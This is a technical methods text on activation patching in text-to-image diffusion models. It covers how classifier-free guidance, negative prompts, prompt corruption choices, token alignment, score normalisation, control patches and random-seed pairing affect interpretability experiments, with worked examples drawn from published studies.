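The same conditional patch at $w = 3$ would shift the guided prediction by $3d$, so a layer tested at $w = 7.5$ would seem 2.5 times as influential as an identical layer tested at $w = 3$. A restoration score, which divides the recovered change by the total change, can remove this dependence on $w$ if the latent is held fixed. The clean, corrupted and patched runs then share the same $e_u$, so every difference between them is proportional to $w$, and $w$ cancels in the ratio.

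It does not cancel in the finished image, because guidance also changes how later steps respond to the disturbance. The derivative $J_t$ of the guided prediction is $wJ_c - (w-1)J_u$, where $J_c$ and $J_u$ are the derivatives of the two branches. In the earlier one-dimensional example, if $J_c = 0.5$ and $J_u = 0.6$, a disturbance at $w = 1$ grows to 1.6 times its size over twenty steps, as before. At $w = 7.5$, the combined derivative is −0.15 and the disturbance grows about ninefold. If $J_u$ is 0.4 instead, the disturbance at $w = 7.5$ shrinks to about a quarter of its size. These derivatives are invented, but they show why dividing an image score by $w$ cannot make two experiments comparable. Readers also cannot convert between results when a paper omits the scale or the branch.

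### Copying into both branches

"We patched both branches" can describe three different interventions.

One is to copy each branch from its counterpart, so the donor's unconditional activation goes into the recipient's unconditional branch. Both runs use the same empty prompt there. With a recomputed donor the latent is the same too, so the copied activation equals the one it replaces, $d_u$ is exactly zero, and patching both branches gives the same result as patching the conditional branch alone. With a stored donor, $d_u$ is zero at the first step and afterwards reflects the difference between the two half-formed pictures. If the conditional shift is the sum of a prompt part $p$ and a picture part $q$, and the unconditional shift is roughly $q$, the guided shift is

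$$w(p + q) - (w-1)\,q = wp + q$$

Patching only the conditional branch would give $wp + wq$. With stored donors, copying each branch's activations into the same branch is therefore better for studying the prompt, because guidance then amplifies what came from the donor's words but not what came from its picture.

Another is to add the same vector to an activation in both branches. If the later layers respond equally in both, the two outputs shift by the same amount, as in the equal-shift case in the table, and the net effect is $d$.

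The third is to write the donor's conditional activation into both branches, and this can remove guidance altogether. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) describes the text as entering the U-Net through the keys and values of cross-attention. Suppose the experimenter overwrites these with the keys and values of "a blue bicycle against a brick wall" at every layer and in both branches. The two calls of the denoiser now have the same latent, step and text, so they return the same prediction $e_D$:

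$$\hat e = e_D + w\,(e_D - e_D) = e_D$$

The guidance scale no longer affects the result, which is the picture that the blue prompt would have produced at $w = 1$, probably a fuzzy one. An experimenter who sees only a faint blue might wrongly conclude that cross-attention carries little information about colour.

Overwriting a single layer with the same text in both branches removes only that layer's share of the guidance. As a rough illustration, if the layer contributes 1 unit of blueness when it receives the blue prompt and 0 when it receives the red or empty one, patching only the conditional branch adds 7.5 units, while patching both adds 1.

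The cancellation is incomplete in models that receive the prompt through a second input. Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5 also condition the denoiser on a pooled embedding, a single vector that summarises the prompt, so the two branches still differ unless the experimenter equalises that vector as well.

Unrelated disturbances in the two branches don't cancel either. At $w = 7.5$, independent errors of equal size add up to $\sqrt{7.5^2 + 6.5^2} \approx 9.9$ times the size of one. In a small example from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at a scale of 4.5, Mazur and colleagues rebuilt one denoiser call at the highest noise level from their simplified parts and compared the resulting latent with the original. The mean cosine similarity was 0.960 when they rebuilt both branches and 0.965 when they rebuilt only the conditional one. An error common to both branches would have had a much smaller effect when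 both were rebuilt.

### Which branch published experiments patch

Basu and colleagues' equation for the U-Net puts the restored network in both terms:

$$\hat e^{\,\text{restored}} = e^{\,\text{restored}}_c + \alpha\,(e^{\,\text{restored}}_c - e^{\,\text{restored}}_u)$$

The equation is compatible with copying each branch's activation from its clean counterpart, and also with writing the clean conditional activation into both branches. They corrupted a word of the prompt, and the empty prompt contains no such word, so copying from the counterpart has nothing to restore in the unconditional branch. If they wrote the conditional activation into both branches, guidance did not amplify each restored layer's contribution, and the layer's score may understate its importance.

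When the same paper restores a text encoder layer, only the conditional terms change, so the full factor $w$ applies. One of the paper's main contrasts is between a text encoder with a single important state and a U-Net with many. The CLIP-Scores behind this contrast are comparable only if the U-Net activations were copied between matching branches. The paper gives no value for $\alpha$.

| Experiment | Branches changed | Scale |
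|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues, U-Net layers | both | not given |
| Basu and colleagues, text encoder | conditional | not given |
| *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, altered text input | conditional | $w$ applies in full |
| Mazur and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, interventions | both | 4.5 |
| Mazur and colleagues, FLUX.1 [dev] | there is only one | 3.5, as an input |

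Mazur and colleagues report that they multiply a feature's activation by a constant in both branches of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Even so, guidance probably amplifies some features' effects more than others. A text-side feature that responds to the words "stop sign" should be close to zero in the unconditional branch, where those words are absent. Multiplying it there changes little, so guidance scales its effect in the conditional branch by about 4.5. An image-side feature for red regions can be active in both branches, in which case much of its effect cancels.

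### Negative prompts

Many image generators let the user enter a negative prompt, which describes what the picture should avoid. It replaces the empty prompt, so the formula becomes $\hat e = e_n + w(e_c - e_n)$, where $e_n$ is the prediction made with the negative prompt. The sampler then moves away from whatever $e_n$ represents.

A negative prompt is thus a patch in the unconditional branch, whose prediction is multiplied by $-(w-1)$. In a U-Net where text enters only through cross-attention, writing the keys and values of "a blue bicycle" into every cross-attention layer of that branch gives exactly the same image as using "a blue bicycle" as the negative prompt. Comparing the two images is therefore another way to test the patching code.

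Donor and recipient runs should use the same negative prompt. If they don't, $d_u$ is no longer zero at the first step, and the experimenter may attribute the resulting change to the words under study. A negative prompt that names the attribute would also counteract any attempt to restore it.

### Guidance in only part of the trajectory

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested whether guidance is useful at every step. They applied it only within an interval of noise levels and set $w$ to 1 elsewhere. On ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, the best setting for their largest model applied guidance at 6 of 32 steps with $w = 2.0$. This improved FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 1.81 to 1.40 (lower is better). At high noise levels, guidance drew the images towards a few standard compositions, and at low noise levels it made little difference. For Stable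 Diffusion XL, they chose by eye an interval covering half the steps, with $w = 16$.

In that last setting, a shift in the conditional branch is multiplied by 16 inside the interval and by 1 outside it. A shift in the unconditional branch is multiplied by −15 inside the interval and has no effect outside it, where the program can skip that branch. If an experimenter swept a patch across the trajectory, a layer that shifted the conditional prediction equally at every step would appear to matter mostly in the middle because of the sampler's settings. Recording $d_c$ before the sampler combines the branches separates the layer's contribution from this multiplier.

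They also tried switching guidance on or off at one step at a time. These tests consistently underestimated the harm from guidance, which suggested to them that the harm builds up over consecutive steps. A patch whose effect passes through the guidance term may accumulate in the same way, so finding no effect at each single step does not rule out an effect over ten steps.

### Models with guidance built in

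FLUX.1 [dev] is a guidance-distilled model, meaning it was trained to imitate in one call the combined prediction of a guided model. A run of 50 steps therefore takes 50 calls instead of 100. The model takes the guidance scale as an input, along with the step and the pooled prompt embedding, and these determine how each block rescales and shifts its activations.

There is no unconditional branch to patch and no place for an ordinary negative prompt, unless the user adds a second model call and combines the two predictions. The algebra above no longer applies, because the prediction is a single function $e(z_t, c, t, w)$ and $w$ affects it throughout the network. A patch changes the prediction, but no formula separates the layer's effect from its amplification by guidance. Donor and recipient runs must use the same scale, since the activations depend on it. Mazur and colleagues trained their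 replacement networks for FLUX.1 [dev] at a scale of 3.5 and report all results for the model at that value.

Comparisons between the two kinds of model are therefore difficult. In one experiment, Mazur and colleagues used prompts with unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, and suppressed a feature for red along with three related text features. Among the images that had been red without the intervention, the requested colour appeared in 81.9% on FLUX.1 [dev] and 65.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The intervention destroyed the object in 7.2% and 33.3% of them, respectively. The nominal strength was the same on both models, but guidance amplified the intervention outside the network only on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The models also differ in architecture and in the size of their feature activations, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to guidance.

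### A protocol for reporting

1. Give the guidance formula, the scale, any negative prompt and any interval of steps.
2. For each branch, state what the patch writes and which branch of the donor run it came from.
3. Run the experiment at $w = 1$, where $\hat e = e_c$ and the shift is simply $d_c$. A patch in the unconditional branch alone must now leave the image unchanged. Many programs process the two branches as halves of one batch and drop one half at this scale, so the experimenter should check that the patch still reaches the right one.
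4. Repeat it at the working scale, and compare each patched image with an unpatched image at the same scale. Changing $w$ can rearrange a picture by itself: in one of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' examples, a dog's head moves as the scale rises.
5. Report both results, along with how often the clean run shows the attribute at each scale. At $w = 1$ the attribute may be missing even without corruption, which leaves nothing to restore.

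The run at $w = 1$ needs only the conditional branch, so for the sweep of 7,000 images at 50 steps it adds 350,000 denoiser calls to the original 700,000. On a guidance-distilled model, the nearest equivalent is repeating the experiment at two input guidance scales, though a scale of 1 reproduces an unguided model only if the distillation covered that value. A layer that matters at 7.5 but hardly at 1 may have only a small effect on the conditional prediction, and guidance then enlarges that effect.

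## Choosing the prompt pair and the corruption

A patch can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two runs. If one prompt is "a red bicycle" and the other "a blue bicycle", a layer that gives the bicycle its shape may have nearly the same activation in both, so copying it changes little even if the layer is important. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that depend on which politician is named, but misses those that encode only that the answer is a country.

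The second run therefore determines what the experiment can find. For the clean prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the usual options are:

| Second run | Example | What differs from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the subject's tokens | same words, with noise added to the vectors for "Van Gogh" | the artist, plus whatever the noise disrupts |
| Noise instead of the whole text embedding | no usable prompt | everything in the prompt, plus disruption |
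| One name swapped | "a house in the style of Monet" | which artist |
| Generic alternative | "a house in the style of painting" | this artist as against an unspecified painting |
| Words deleted | "a house in the style of" | the artist, the grammar and the prompt's length |
| Empty prompt | no words | everything in the prompt, and guidance |

If the corrupted prompt is empty, both guidance branches receive the same text and guidance has no effect. The clean and corrupted images will then differ in contrast and composition as well as subject, so a patch that restores some of the contrast may look like a partial success.

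With a generic alternative prompt, a patch can appear to succeed just by ruining the picture. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* replaces a named artist with "in the style of painting", and counts a patch as successful if the picture matches the original prompt less well. For facts, such as who the British monarch is, the same paper measures whether the picture moves towards an updated prompt, which damage alone is unlikely to achieve. A style experiment could do the same by replacing Van Gogh with Monet and measuring whether the picture moves towards the Monet prompt.

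Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring a model, and a wide range of changes for confirming a hypothesis about it. Swapping red for blue is a narrow change, so to confirm that a set of layers handles colour, the experimenter would also vary the object, the background and the wording.

### Noise on the embeddings

Basu and colleagues add noise to the embeddings of the words that name an attribute. This requires no second prompt, so it also works for words with no obvious counterpart. But the noisy embeddings can be unlike those of any real text. Studies of language models often use noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. If the noise is independent of the embedding and all coordinates have the same spread, the noisy embedding lies about $\sqrt{1^2+3^2} \approx 3.2$ times as far from the average embedding as an ordinary one does.

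The effect of the noise also depends on where it is added. Noise added to the text encoder's input passes through twelve blocks and a final normalisation, which returns the vectors to an ordinary length, though they may still be unlike any that a real prompt would produce. Noise added to the encoder's output goes straight into the cross-attention keys and values. An unusually long key gives extreme attention scores, so an image position may put nearly all of its attention weight on that token, or almost none. Guidance then multiplies the resulting error in the conditional branch.

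When Basu and colleagues trace the text encoder, they must add the noise at its input, because they restore layers inside it. In the U-Net experiment, their description would fit noise added at either the encoder's input or its output. They don't report the noise scale, which makes the experiment hard to repeat. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noise corruption is highly sensitive to the noise level. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a language model can still answer correctly.

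In an appendix, Basu and colleagues replaced the whole text embedding with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. Restoring a single residual layer in a down block brought the object back in the pictures they show, and they conclude that certain activations can bypass the text completely. The design supports a weaker conclusion, because cross-attention layers before the restored one apparently still received the real caption, and skip connections pass their results to the up blocks. The comparison with randomly chosen layers is also uneven, since the number of later layers that receive noise depends on the restored layer's depth.

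### Noise compared with word replacement

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with word replacement. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal token counts, and corrupted each clean prompt either by swapping the subject's name or by adding noise at three standard deviations. In GPT-2 XL, they restored five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time, at the last token of the name. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16 that hardly stood out with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. In some arithmetic tasks on GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper result.

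Another of their experiments suggests why. GPT-2 small can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and a few attention heads copy the name to the output. Over 500 clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads worked as before but attended to "John" instead of "Mary". When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads put 0.26 of their attention on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

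Zhang and Nanda then restored an earlier group of heads that controls the copying. This brought the logit difference to 1.04 after word replacement but only 0.49 after noise. The noise had apparently damaged the mechanism that the restored signal needed. If so, an important component can receive a low score. They call this evidence tentative. They recommend replacement wherever a similar word with the same number of tokens exists.

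The results also depended on which word was corrupted. Corrupting the second "John" failed to reveal most of the copying heads, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique. Similarly, in a prompt for a red bicycle, corrupting "red" and corrupting "bicycle" are separate experiments.

All of these tests used language models with at most 6 billion parameters. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* applies both noise and prompt swaps to the same diffusion models and gets different maps of the important layers. However, its noise and prompt-swap experiments also differ in the direction of the patch, the kinds of component and the use of the score, so they don't replicate Zhang and Nanda's comparison. A replication would keep these and the seeds fixed and change only how the prompt is corrupted.

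### The probe captions of Basu and colleagues

Basu and colleagues built their captions by filling the slots of short templates:

| Attribute | Template | Combinations | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A photo of *object* in *location* | 24 objects, 7 locations | 168 |
| Style | A *object* in the style of *artist or period* | 80 objects, 7 styles | 560 |
| Colour | A *colour* *object* | 80 objects, 7 colours | 560 |
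| Action | An *animal* *action* | 14 animals, 4 actions | 56 |

("tv" appears twice in the list of 24 objects, so there are at most 161 different object captions.)

They wrote 96 more captions for count, asking for two, four, six or eight objects in a room. They did not trace this attribute because Stable Diffusion often drew the wrong number even in the clean run, which leaves no correct count to restore. Another 96 captions were for viewpoint, which the model also rendered unreliably, and they show only an illustration for these.

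A template holds the rest of the sentence constant, so any difference between the runs comes from the word in the slot. But filling in every combination produces some poor test cases. The colour set includes "a yellow banana", and if noise removes the word "yellow", the banana will probably still be yellow. The object set includes an oven in a kitchen, where an oven may appear without being named. Sets with fewer captions also give less precise averages. Action has 56 captions and style has 560, so if scores vary equally from caption to caption, the average for action has about $\sqrt{560/56} \approx 3.2$ times the sampling error of the average for style.

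*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* concerns the underlying problem that a model must fill in every detail the prompt leaves open. In a related case, Basu and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion to replace the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, but prompts that mentioned the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. Before patching, the experimenter should therefore check on several seeds that the corrupted prompt produces images without the attribute. Unusual combinations help, because a model is unlikely to make a banana blue by default.

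### Swapping keywords and removing words

Staniszewski and colleagues studied text in generated images, using two benchmarks of 400 prompts each. One uses a single template, 'A sign that says "…"', and the other describes more varied scenes, such as a garden with a word written among the flowers. Both use the same keywords from Wikipedia. The researchers used 100 prompts from each benchmark to find the relevant layers and the other 300 to test applications. To make the second prompt of a pair, they kept the template and replaced the keyword with one from another prompt in the set. The old and new words should therefore be about equally hard to draw on average, and a text-recognition program can check for either.

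Changing only the word in a prompt cannot show whether the selected layers ignore the scene, so one experiment also varied the scene. With a recipient prompt such as "A book cover with text 'Love'", the layers were patched from a prompt that changed only the word, or from one that changed both word and scene, such as "A sign that says 'STOP'". In Stable Diffusion XL, the new word appeared more often in both cases. The picture's match with the new scene barely moved, from 0.436 without a change of prompt to 0.440 when both changed, which showed that the layers ignore the scene.

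Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, remove one word at a time from a prompt and regenerate the image with the same seed. They record cross-attention in Stable Diffusion throughout denoising and use it to map where each token contributes. For each attention head, they compute a "spike score", which measures how far the distribution of token contributions shifts when the word is removed. They report that, on prompts that combine several objects or describe relations between them, heads specialise and the patterns change over the denoising steps.

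The spike score shows which heads respond to a missing word, but a head can respond strongly yet have little influence on the picture. Copying the head's activation between the two runs would test that influence. At later steps, a spike may reflect the changed latent rather than the missing word.

Deleting a word from the prompt shifts the later words to earlier positions. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) avoids this by masking tokens in the attention scores of Stable Diffusion 1.4. A masked token receives no weight, the softmax redistributes its share among the other tokens, and they keep their positions. However, the text encoder has already processed the full prompt, so the vectors of later tokens may still carry information about the masked word.

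### Token alignment

Suppose each word of "a red bicycle against a brick wall" is one token. With the start token at position 0, "red" is at position 2 and "bicycle" is at position 3. Replacing "red" with "dark green" moves "bicycle" to position 4 and puts "green" at position 3. An experimenter who then copies the activation at position 3 from this run into the original run replaces the activation for "bicycle" with the one for "green". Swapping one word for another can cause the same shift if the tokenizer splits one of them, so the experimenter should count tokens rather than words.

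Staniszewski and colleagues copy the keys and values of all text tokens together, so the two prompts can differ in length. Patching individual tokens requires either prompts of equal length or a table that matches tokens by their role in the sentence.

Changing one word can change the text encoder's output at many positions, even when both prompts have the same number of tokens. CLIP's text encoder is causal (each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones), and Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 positions. Changing "red" to "blue" therefore changes 75 of the 77 vectors (positions 2 to 76), all except those for the start token and the first "a". In encoders that read in both directions, such as T5, the vectors for earlier tokens change too.

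Word order affects comparisons between the attributes that Basu and colleagues study. In "a red bicycle" the colour precedes the object, so noise on "red" at the encoder's input also changes the vector for "bicycle". Noise on "Monet" in "a bicycle in the style of Monet" leaves that vector intact. Adding the noise at the encoder's output instead may leave the corruption incomplete, because the end token and the padding still contain information about the clean word.

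There is some evidence that such tokens matter. In *Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions* (2026), cross-attention scores for the prompt "A man is cooking, Minecraft Style." were highest mainly on padding tokens rather than on words such as "man" or "Minecraft". But high attention does not prove that a token carries meaning. For the prompt "A horned pelican" in Stable Diffusion 3, *ADAPT* (2026) found high attention to the start token at every step, although causal attention keeps that token's CLIP vector the same for all prompts.

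*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an intervention. It replaces the tokens of Qwen-Image's fixed template, which contain no words from the user, with an average shared across prompts. This changes the content of some images considerably and of others much less. Patching only the changed word may therefore miss information that the encoder or denoiser has moved to other tokens.

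The start token also provides a test of the code. In a U-Net with ordinary cross-attention and a CLIP encoder, copying the start token's keys and values from another prompt must leave the image unchanged.

### The normalised score

The rescaled score used in patching language models, (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), also works for images if the experimenter can measure how strongly the attribute appears in a picture. If the measure is 0.30 for the clean picture, 0.20 for the corrupted one and 0.27 for the patched one, the score is 0.07 / 0.10 = 0.7, so the patch recovered 70% of what the corruption removed.

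Normalising can change how a published result looks. Staniszewski and colleagues measure the overlap between the letters of the intended word and those that the recognition program reads. After patching, the new word scored 0.324 in Stable Diffusion XL and 0.333 in Stable Diffusion 3, which looks like a tie. Without a patch, it already scored 0.206 and 0.231, because unrelated words share letters. When the models drew words from their own prompts, they scored 0.354 and 0.544. Taking those figures as the clean values for the new words as well gives

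$$\frac{0.324-0.206}{0.354-0.206} \approx 0.80 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.333-0.231}{0.544-0.231} \approx 0.33.$$

By this estimate, the patch achieved most of what Stable Diffusion XL can do and about a third of what Stable Diffusion 3 can do.

Basu and colleagues use the patched picture's CLIP-Score without normalising it, reasoning that every layer tested on a caption has the same corrupted picture. This is enough to rank layers within a caption, but not to compare colour with style, whose clean and corrupted scores may differ.

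The normalised score becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted values are close. If they are 0.30 and 0.20, an error of 0.01 in the patched value moves the score by 0.1. If they are 0.30 and 0.29, the same error moves it by 1, enough to make no effect look like full recovery. One such pair can also dominate an average. Suppose one prompt pair scores 0.7, as above, and another scores −3 because its clean, corrupted and patched values are 0.30, 0.29 and 0.26. The mean of the two scores is −1.15. Adding the numerators and denominators separately before dividing gives 0.04 / 0.11, or about 0.36.

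The experimenter should set a minimum gap between the clean and corrupted values of the measure before looking at any patched images, and report how many prompt pairs fall below it. This minimum should exceed the measure's ordinary variation between seeds.

### Restoration and injection on the same pair

Swapping a word lets the experimenter patch in both directions. Restoration patches one layer's activations from the Van Gogh run into the Monet run to test whether that layer can restore Van Gogh's style. Injection patches the same layer from the Monet run into the Van Gogh run to test whether this is enough to remove the style. For injection, the share of the attribute lost is (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted).

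As with the logic gates, the two shares can differ. If restoring a layer recovers 0.2 of the style but overwriting it in the clean run removes 0.9, the style depends on both that layer and others. If restoring it recovers 0.9 but overwriting it removes only 0.1, the layer can supply the style alone, and other layers can replace it. With restoration alone, the first layer would seem minor and the second crucial.

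The reverse patch is harder to interpret when the corruption is noise, because it copies a damaged activation into an intact run and there is no second artist whose style could appear in the picture.

### Control patches

A patch might change the picture by disturbing the model rather than through the information in the donor's activation. To test for this, one can copy the same layer's activation from an unrelated prompt that does not suggest the attribute being studied, such as "a bowl of soup on a table". If this restores Van Gogh's style as well as patching from the clean prompt does, the layer's clean activation is not supplying the information about the artist.

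Patching a randomly chosen component shows whether the location matters. The random component should have the same type and resolution as the one under study, since a high-resolution layer has many more values to overwrite. A sweep across layers already includes these comparisons, but the best of 70 layers will look better than most random ones by chance alone. The experimenter should therefore choose the layer using one set of prompts and compare it with random layers using another.

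Noise of matched size tests whether any change of the same magnitude would do. If $h_D$ and $h_R$ are the donor's and recipient's activations and $u$ is a random vector, the control inserts

$$h_R + \lVert h_D - h_R\rVert\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

so that the change has the same length as the real patch but a random direction. This is a lenient control, because later layers may respond weakly to most random directions. A stricter version takes the difference between the activations for two unrelated prompts as $u$, so that the control moves the activation in a direction that the network produces in ordinary use.

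## Controlling the random seed

Two runs can produce different images just because they use different random numbers, however well the experimenter has chosen the prompts. With a deterministic sampler the seed fixes only the initial noise $z_T$. A stochastic sampler also adds fresh noise at every step, and the seed fixes that too. The general DDIM update is

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;e + \sigma_t\,\epsilon_t$$

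where $\hat z_0$ is the current guess at the finished latent, $e$ the predicted noise, $\epsilon_t$ the fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ its size, which is zero in a deterministic sampler.

If the patched and unpatched runs use the same noise $\epsilon_t$, it cancels in the difference between their latents, and any remaining difference comes from the patch. If each run draws its own noise, every step adds $\sigma_t(\epsilon'_t - \epsilon_t)$ to the difference. This term has variance $2\sigma_t^2$ at every position, and later steps can enlarge it just as they can enlarge the effect of a patch.

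*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) tests whether the initial noise or the noise added during sampling matters more. The researchers began a 40-step run with one seed and switched to another at an early, middle or late step. The switch made no visible difference, and they concluded that the initial noise controls the content. However, they used a DDIM sampler from a software library that sets $\sigma_t$ to zero by default. If they kept that default, the sampler added no noise during the run, so switching seeds could not have changed the image. Experiments with a stochastic sampler should therefore still match the noise between runs at every step.

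### Reproducing the same noise

In PyTorch, the CPU and GPU random-number generators produce different noise from the same seed, so a methods section should name the generator. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* does this by including the call `torch.Generator("cuda").manual_seed(seed)`.

The noise also depends on the order of the draws. If one generator supplies the noise for a batch of four images, the third image's noise depends on its place in the batch. If a patched run uses a stochastic sampler and resumes from a latent saved at step 20, it must also restore the generator's state at that step, or the sampler will add different noise from the original run.

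Some fast samplers begin at low resolution and add noise when they switch to a higher one. *Same Seed, Different Picture?* (2026) reports that leaving out the fine-scale noise at this switch raised LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, by 0.240 on FLUX.1 [dev] and 0.091 on Qwen-Image.

The simplest safeguard is to generate all the noise once, save the arrays and load them in every run. Results can still differ between graphics cards, which may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. The donor and recipient runs should therefore use the same type of card and the same batch size. The identity check measures how much variation remains.

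### What the seed changes in the image

Patching studies usually start both runs from the same noise, mainly because the seed determines much of an image's layout. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* uses the same noise for its clean and altered images, and Mazur and colleagues compare each altered image with a baseline from the same seed.

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* examines about 46 million images generated with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, using seeds 0 to 1,023 for each of 22,512 prompts. A classifier could tell with 99.99% accuracy which of the 1,024 seeds had produced a Stable Diffusion image. Some of the prompts combined 40 objects with 22 modifiers, as in "a red truck" and "a shiny truck". For a given object, its position, size and depth depended largely on the seed and changed little with the modifier. If "a red bicycle" and "a blue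 bicycle" share a seed, the bicycle will therefore usually be in about the same place in both images, and most of the difference will come from the colour word.

Seeds also affect whether the model follows the prompt. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of various kinds and generated 480 images with each of five seeds. The best seed gave the right number in 41.0% of images and the worst in 28.3% ($p = 1.2\times10^{-4}$). On new kinds of object, the figures for the best and worst seeds were 38.3% and 17.5%. Li and colleagues attribute this to layout, with some seeds tending to produce a two-by-two grid, which leaves room for four objects, and others crowding everything into a small area.

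*Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports that some initial noises yield images that fit the prompt even under weak guidance, while others yield images that drift from it even under strong guidance. In *Determinism of Randomness*, Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) improved prompt alignment by adjusting the initial noise using the model's response to the prompt at a high noise level.

*VisualPrompter* (2025), however, calls the seed's influence statistically negligible, based on five seeds and more than a thousand prompts. *WISE* (2025) also found stable model rankings across five seeds. Both results are averages over varied prompts, where a seed's layout may help with one prompt and hurt with another. Li and colleagues' prompts all asked for the same number of objects, so a seed's layout could consistently help or consistently hurt. Patching experiments usually build their prompts from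 a template, which makes them more like Li and colleagues' experiment.

The FID scores in *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* are an apparent exception, ranging from 21.60 for the best seed to 31.97 for the worst, each over 10,000 varied prompts. But FID also gets worse when images lack variety, and images made from a single seed resemble one another in layout. Randomly mixed seeds scored 19.33 on another set of prompts, better than the best single seed, and drawing only from the 65 best seeds improved this only slightly, to 19.05.

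### The gain from pairing

Sharing a seed between the patched and unpatched images also reduces the number of images an experiment needs. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the scores of the patched and unpatched images for seed $i$. If both have standard deviation $s$ and their correlation is $r$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_i - y_i) = s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2 = 2s^2(1-r)$$

and averaging over $n$ independent seeds gives

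$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{difference}) = \frac{2s^2(1-r)}{n}$$

With unrelated seeds $r = 0$, so pairing reduces the required number of seeds by a factor of $1/(1-r)$.

As an illustration, suppose that CLIP-Scores have $s = 0.03$ and $r = 0.8$, and that the experimenter wants a standard error of 0.002. Paired runs then need

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.03^2 \times 0.2}{0.002^2} = 90$$

seeds, or 180 images. Independent runs need 450 seeds in each arm, or 900 images. In a sweep across layers the saving is larger still, because every layer can be compared with the same 90 unpatched images.

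The correlation $r$ depends on the patch. A patch that acts only in the last few steps changes little of the image, so $r$ may be close to 1. A patch from the first step can rearrange the whole scene, and if $r$ falls to 0.3, the same precision requires 315 seeds. A small pilot run gives a better estimate of $r$ than a guess. Pairing is also standard for comparing whole methods. *Images Talk Back* (2026) uses the same initial noise for all methods, with six seeds for each of 553 prompts, or 3,318 images per method.

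### The mismatched-seed test

Using the same seed for both runs can make it hard to tell what a patch transferred. If the patch makes the recipient's image look like the donor's, it may have copied the donor's partly formed image, or it may have passed on the donor's prompt, which would produce the same image from the same noise.

In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) paired 703 prompts at random to make 3,515 pairs and ran both prompts of each pair from the same noise. They then copied the image-side channels with the largest average activations in the middle layers from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient). On FLUX.1 [schnell], they copied 1,024 channels at every step. Measured with CLIP's image encoder, the patched images scored 98.0 for similarity to the donor's image and 53.4 for similarity to the recipient's. The channels thus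 carried nearly everything that distinguished the two images, but because both runs started from the same noise, the score can't show whether the channels carried the donor's particular picture or only the content of its prompt.

The experimenter can separate them by starting the donor run from different noise than the recipient run. Suppose the donor run produces a blue bicycle on the left, and the unpatched recipient run produces a red one on the right.

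| Patched image | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Blue bicycle on the right | The activation carries the colour independently of the donor's layout |
| Blue bicycle on the left | The activation carries the donor's composition, and so image content |
| Red bicycle on the right, blue patch on the left | The activation carries colour tied to a position in the image |
| No change, or a damaged image | The test is inconclusive |

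A useful control gives both runs the same prompt but different seeds. The prompt then cannot explain any shift towards the donor's composition.

The test requires stored donor activations, because recomputed ones would be based on the recipient's latent and would not reflect the donor's noise. It is also uninformative for the keys and values of ordinary cross-attention, which are the same for every seed.

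In another experiment, Turri and colleagues come closer to a mismatched-seed test. Their donor run reconstructs a photograph of a particular subject, and they copy its activations into a run whose prompt describes a new setting. On FLUX.1 [dev], their method scored 85.9 for similarity to the reconstructed subject, compared with 67.0 for TokenVerse, an existing method that transfers activations on the text side. It scored lower than TokenVerse for matching the prompt, at 75.3 compared with 82.5. These scores suggest that the copied channels carry a subject's appearance into a new scene, but don't show whether the channels also carry its position.

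A patch may fail under mismatched seeds because the same grid position shows a bicycle in one run and a wall in the other. *Eye-for-an-eye* (2024) addresses this problem when transferring appearance between images. It matches positions by meaning before copying features, so that the colour of one bird's belly goes to the other bird's belly. If a failed patch succeeds after such matching, the activation does carry the attribute, but in a form tied to position.

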